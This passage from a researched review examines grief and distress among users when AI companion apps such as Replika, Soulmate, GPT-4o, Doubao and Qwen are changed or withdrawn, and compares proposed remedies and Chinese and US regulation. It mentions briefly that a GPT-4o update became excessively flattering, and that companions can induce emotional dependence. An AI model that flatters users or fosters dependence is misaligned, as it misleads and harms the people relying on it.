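De Freitas has since made a stronger claim about these relationships. In a May 2026 working paper, which HBS AI Institute summarises, he argues that AI companions are "hyper attachment objects". Attachment in this sense has four signs:

- wanting to stay close to someone;
- distress at separation;
- turning to that person for comfort;
- drawing enough security from the relationship to explore the world independently.

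He argues that companion users show all four, and that companions may even surpass human partners in some ways because they are always available, constantly affirm their users and are unlikely to reject them. An abrupt update can make a companion unreliable, which he links to anxiety and dysfunctional attachment.

The review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found true attachment unproven, and the evidence in the summary of De Freitas's paper does little to change that. It includes a study of 14 Replika users who talked to their companions at regular times, such as before bed or during lunch, but people can have a regular habit, such as checking the news before bed, without being attached to it. It also includes the finding that users rated their relationship with Replika as closer than any human relationship except family. Closeness is not one of the four signs of attachment, and people can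 feel close to a colleague without depending on that colleague for security.

The reaction to the loss of ERP is better evidence, since it looks like distress at separation. But people are also distressed when a favourite series ends, so distress alone cannot establish attachment. The fourth sign would be the strongest evidence and is probably the hardest to demonstrate. Researchers would have to show that having a companion makes users more confident in the rest of their lives, and that they lose some of that confidence when the companion changes.

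De Freitas's paper also proposes that users become caregivers, because companions act as though they have feelings. Rocha's posts fit this idea well. A user who tells a filtered chatbot that it is not to blame is looking after it, and may be upset on its behalf as well as her own. None of the surveys included questions about that kind of distress.

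## Do other AI updates and shutdowns cause the same reaction, and what reduces it?

Users of other chatbots have reacted to updates and shutdowns much as Replika's users did, and some have grieved even when the company warned them in advance. The broadest comparison so far suggests that reactions are worse when users lose something their relationship depended on and when the company offers no practical help. Little evidence supports most proposed remedies, and some would make it harder to withdraw a product that harms people.

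### Soulmate, GPT-4o and China's companions

Later in 2023 another companion app, Soulmate, shut down after about a week's notice. Jaime Banks collected written accounts from 58 users around that time. According to the summary of her results in *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), users often described the closure as a death, literal or metaphorical, and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. These users grieved even though their companion had not first turned into someone else, so grief does not require a perceived change of identity.

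OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o in August 2025 was closer to the Replika case, because ChatGPT itself kept running. GPT-5 became the default model, and most users lost access to GPT-4o. The published article counts this as an update announced in advance, but users had little time to prepare. According to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), OpenAI announced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o over 6 and 7 August. Within days, after protests under the hashtag #Keep4o, it restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

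Lai studied 1,482 English-language #Keep4o posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work and similar tasks, and 6% did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts using a campaign hashtag, so they cannot show how ChatGPT users in general felt. But some users directly expressed identity discontinuity. One wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

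Lai also examined whether the loss of choice drove the protest. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely to make demands about rights or consent (27.7% compared with 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or attachment. Giving users a choice of model might therefore reduce protest without reducing grief much. The link with rights is weaker evidence than it looks, because complaining about a forced change is already close to talking about rights.

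In July 2026, two of China's biggest AI apps, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, removed the feature that let users build their own characters. New national rules on humanlike AI took effect the same month. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) explains that these characters, which the companies called "agents", were chatbots for role-play and conversation, not software that shops or makes bookings. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that Doubao announced on 3 July that it would remove the feature on 15 July. Qwen told users on 4 July that humanlike and user-made agents would stop on 10 July.

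A 24-year-old student named Li had talked to her Doubao companion, sometimes for five hours a day or more. She told Sixth Tone that she understood the business and regulatory reasons for the shutdown but not its bluntness, and that it felt like a breakup (*China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, 2026). Jiang (2026) interviewed more than ten users for *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"). One, recently bereaved, missed the announcement and discovered the loss three days later, when she wanted to talk to her companion about the death.

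Jiang also found that some campaigners publicly denied any emotional dependence and said they were defending their "digital intellectual property". Several users had faced contempt when others learned of their relationships, so they had a reason to present grief as a consumer complaint. The same may be true of some Replika users who wrote about refunds. If so, counting complaints separately from expressions of grief understates the grief.

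| Case | What users lost | Notice | What they could keep or recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Erotic roleplay | None | The companion; earlier users got ERP back after seven weeks |
| Soulmate, 2023 | The whole service | About a week | No help from the company |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | One model | About a day at most | The model, within days, for paying users |
| Doubao, July 2026 | User-made companions | 12 days | Data until 15 October; transfer to a sister app |
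| Qwen, July 2026 | User-made companions | 6 days | No access to settings or past conversations |

People grieved in every case, with or without warning. The cases differ in too many other ways to tell whether warning people reduced their grief.

### Thirty disruptions compared

Do and colleagues tried to make that comparison systematically by cataloguing 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Eleven withdrew a service, character or model. Seven limited how much users could chat or how much of their history they could keep, and five limited what they could talk about. Four changed the underlying model, and two removed a way of reaching the companion, such as an iPhone app. The remaining one, Replika's removal of ERP, took away a feature.

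The researchers had enough Reddit data to measure a reaction to 19 of these events. They gathered about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums, from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after it. Automatic classifiers labelled each post or comment for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The researchers used a word list to measure how positive and how emotionally intense any language of grief was. A statistical model projected each forum's earlier trend forward, using forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to allow for wider changes in mood. It estimated the jump on the day of the disruption and any change in trend afterwards.

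The researchers also coded each event for four features that a company could assess in advance:

- relational discontinuity, meaning that users lost something that supported the relationship, such as a particular model or kind of conversation;
- a vulnerable group of users, such as children;
- poor communication beforehand;
- no transition support, such as exported conversations, access to the old model or a refund.

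Relational discontinuity differs from identity discontinuity. The researchers judged relational discontinuity from the change itself, without asking whether users thought they now had a different companion.

| Expression | Jump after an average disruption | Extra jump with relational discontinuity | Extra jump without transition support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 11.5% | 45.6% | – |
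| Anxiety | 10.1% | – | – |
| Stress | 5.8% | 12.3% | – |
| Loneliness | – | 35.2% | 49.2% |
| Depression | – | 9.7% | 7.7% |

The figures, from Do and colleagues, are changes in the odds that a post or comment contains the expression. A dash means no effect passed their statistical threshold.

These are percentages of small numbers. If 1% of posts contained suicidal language before an average disruption, about 1.1% would contain it afterwards, or roughly one more post in a thousand. This increase is far smaller than the fivefold rise in mental-health terms that De Freitas and colleagues found on the Replika forums, although the two studies measured different things. Grief language also intensified by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

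Several estimates are uncertain. The 95% interval for the average rise in suicidal language runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. The intervals exclude zero more clearly for the effects of relational discontinuity on suicidal language and loneliness, and for the effect of missing support on loneliness. The classifier for suicidal language was trained on a forum for people in crisis and works by matching short strings of words, so it could misclassify some posts about a companion's "death" as posts about the writer's own.

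In contrast to the other results, when users lost something central to the relationship, their grief language was more intense but also more positive. They may have been writing fondly about the companion, as some Replika users did in posts that a classifier had labelled joyful.

#### How long the reaction lasted

Stress fell by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend. At that rate, the initial rise would disappear in about 15 days, slightly longer than the researchers followed the forums. They found no reliable decline in anxiety or suicidal language after an average disruption, so it is unclear how long those rises lasted.

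The differences between events mostly shrank over time. Forums whose users had received no transition support showed more loneliness at first, but the excess faded at a rate that would eliminate it in about ten days. Poor communication made no reliable difference on the first day, but signs of depression then rose by 1.4% a day relative to events with good communication. That would add up to about a fifth after two weeks, though the interval for this estimate also includes zero.

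#### What the comparison leaves out

Do and colleagues included an event only if users lost access completely or there was a documented negative reaction. Their averages therefore apply to disruptive changes and can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary update upsets people. It is also hard to separate the effects of four features with only nineteen events, especially when two of the features are so common in the catalogue. Of its 30 events, 22 involved relational discontinuity and 22 lacked transition support.

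The study found no reliable additional effect for vulnerable users. This is weak reassurance because the finding relies on Reddit posts, and the young children who lost Moxie, a companion robot whose maker ran out of money, were unlikely to post there.

### Which remedies work?

#### Avoiding updates that change the companion

The simplest remedy is to avoid changing whatever users recognise as their companion. The results of Do and colleagues support this, as does the earlier experiment in which a companion in love with hundreds of others caused more mourning than one with better language skills. But companies cannot always predict what users will notice. Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, introduced a model called PipSqueak 2 in an update that Do and colleagues coded as low in relational discontinuity. Users still complained that characters were repetitive and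 no longer consistent with their old personalities.

#### Keeping the old version available

In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, an option to go back to the earlier version reduced mourning by a little under a quarter when a companion had turned cold. OpenAI and Luka both restored what they had removed, so this can be practical, at least for a while. But users can keep an old model only as long as the company chooses to run it, and GPT-4o's users eventually lost it a second time.

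Exporting conversations is a weaker substitute. One of Jiang's interviewees had talked to the same character for 673 days, but she could not transfer her chat history because another user had created the character. She rebuilt the character by hand in another app, but it talked incoherently and she gave up. Doubao let users move characters to its sister app, Maoxiang, but the two apps run on separate servers, and Sixth Tone reported that users doubted the transferred characters would be the same.

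Do and colleagues found that transition support reduces loneliness, but their finding does not show which kind to offer. They counted an event as supported if the company provided any one of several measures, from refunds to mental-health resources, and only eight of the 30 events qualified.

#### Giving notice

In an experiment by Gahui Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, people felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended. The benefit was greatest for those who were more attached. This is the most direct evidence that advance notice helps, though the end of an experimental interaction is a much smaller loss than the end of a two-year relationship.

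The Reddit data are harder to interpret because a warning may shift distress earlier, to the day of the announcement, and the model allows only one starting date per event. Some of the distress could then be counted in the "before" period, which would make warnings look more helpful than they were.

Companies might also reassure users before they plan any change. Abboud, Pitardi and Marriott (2026), in *Feeling Vulnerable With My AI Companion*, analysed 1,131 posts and surveyed 610 people. They found that a company's control over the companion made the relationship feel more unequal, which made users feel more vulnerable and harmed their well-being. The study did not examine an actual loss, but it suggests that a believable commitment about future changes could help even users who never lose anything.

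#### Planning the ending

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, propose that companies design endings into their AI companions. They used a language model to find posts about endings in five Reddit forums and read about 800 closely. They concluded that distress depends on how users interpret a change, in particular how human the companion seems to them, whom they hold responsible, and whether they think the loss is final.

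Users who blamed the platform, as some Replika users blamed the filter, tended to keep trying to rescue their companion. One user repeatedly loaded old conversations into a new system, watched the companion "glitch, and die again", and described being addicted to the cycle. Users who thought the loss was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on, and those who had ended it themselves seemed to find closure more easily.

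Hope of recovery kept some users from moving on, which appears to conflict with the experimental evidence that an option to revert helps. The explanation may be that a button that restores the companion ends the uncertainty, while an archive and a list of workarounds prolong it. The pattern may also be overrepresented in the posts, because people who still hope to fix a companion have a reason to keep asking for help, and people who have moved on may stop posting.

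Poonsiriwong and colleagues go further and say that users' interpretations, rather than the event's characteristics, shaped their reactions. Results from Do and colleagues suggest that the event matters too. Interpretation can explain why two users react differently to the same update, but it doesn't necessarily explain why some updates upset a whole forum more than others.

To make endings clearer, Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed a companion that looks like a cloud, so that users expect it to disappear eventually. When a user has made progress, for instance by contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app suggests ending the relationship. The companion says goodbye, a shared ritual marks the loss, and the user reviews what they have learned. The design is illustrative, and the researchers did not test whether it reduces grief. An app that decides a user is ready to leave could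 also feel like the rejection that hurt Replika's users. Companies that sell subscriptions also have little reason to encourage customers to leave.

### When withdrawal is the right decision

A company may have to change a companion that is harming people. Half of the disruptions that Do and colleagues catalogued had a safety or regulatory reason, a category that also includes copyright claims and app-store rules. After a 14-year-old user's suicide and the legal pressure that followed, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat. It first limited them to two hours a day. Several users called the ban "absolute hell", but Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider it a much-needed intervention.

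Preserving a companion's personality can also preserve its faults. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o too flattering, and OpenAI reversed it within days. A strict rule against changing a companion's character would have required OpenAI to keep the flattering version for anyone who had become attached to it.

Continued access may also prolong dependence. Sixth Tone interviewed a woman who had modelled her Doubao companion on a former boyfriend. Her chatting became an addiction and made her cling harder to the past, yet after the shutdown she paid to build another version elsewhere and said she would pay Doubao to reopen the feature. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* found that companion users may express more distress even without a disruption, so distress after a withdrawal doesn't prove that the withdrawal was a mistake. The 14 days that Do and colleagues studied are long enough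 to capture the immediate harm of a withdrawal, but too short to show whether users were better off six months later.

These are good reasons not to keep every old version running indefinitely, but much weaker reasons for removing a companion without explanation, since a few days' notice and a chance to say goodbye would do little to prolong dependence. An immediate danger to users would justify skipping the notice, but the company could still explain the change and offer support afterwards.

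### What the law requires

De Freitas and colleagues argue to both companies and regulators that users' bonds with their AI companions make updates a risk to well-being. US regulators have treated such apps as general wellness products, a category for low-risk products that receive little scrutiny.

California and New York now have laws on companion chatbots, but neither state appears to require companies to notify or help users when changing or withdrawing a companion. Xin (2026) compares Chinese and American policy in *价值嵌入与程序防御* and describes the American approach as letting users decide what kind of relationship they want, with the law intervening only to prevent extreme outcomes such as suicide and self-harm.

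China's measures go further, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's full Japanese translation. Article 20 requires providers to tell users in advance when they stop offering a service, or to publish a notice promptly if they cannot, but it sets no minimum notice period. Article 16 gives users the right to copy their chat records but does not specify a format. Jiang reports that users had to select messages by hand because there was no official bulk export. Qwen's date for switching off humanlike agents was 10 July, five days before any of these duties took effect.

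The measures ban virtual partners and relatives for minors, and they prohibit pandering to users so much that it induces emotional dependence or damages their real relationships. They did not require Doubao or Qwen to remove companions for adults, and they encourage companionship services for older people. As with Luka and the Italian order, the companies may have removed more than the regulator demanded. An industry observer quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) thought the companies might also want to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects.

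The Chinese measures give less attention to changes that leave a service running. Providers must set safety requirements for upgrades and assess a service's safety when new technology changes it significantly, but they report the result to the authorities, not to users. If a Chinese company made a change like Luka's, the measures would probably not require it to warn users.
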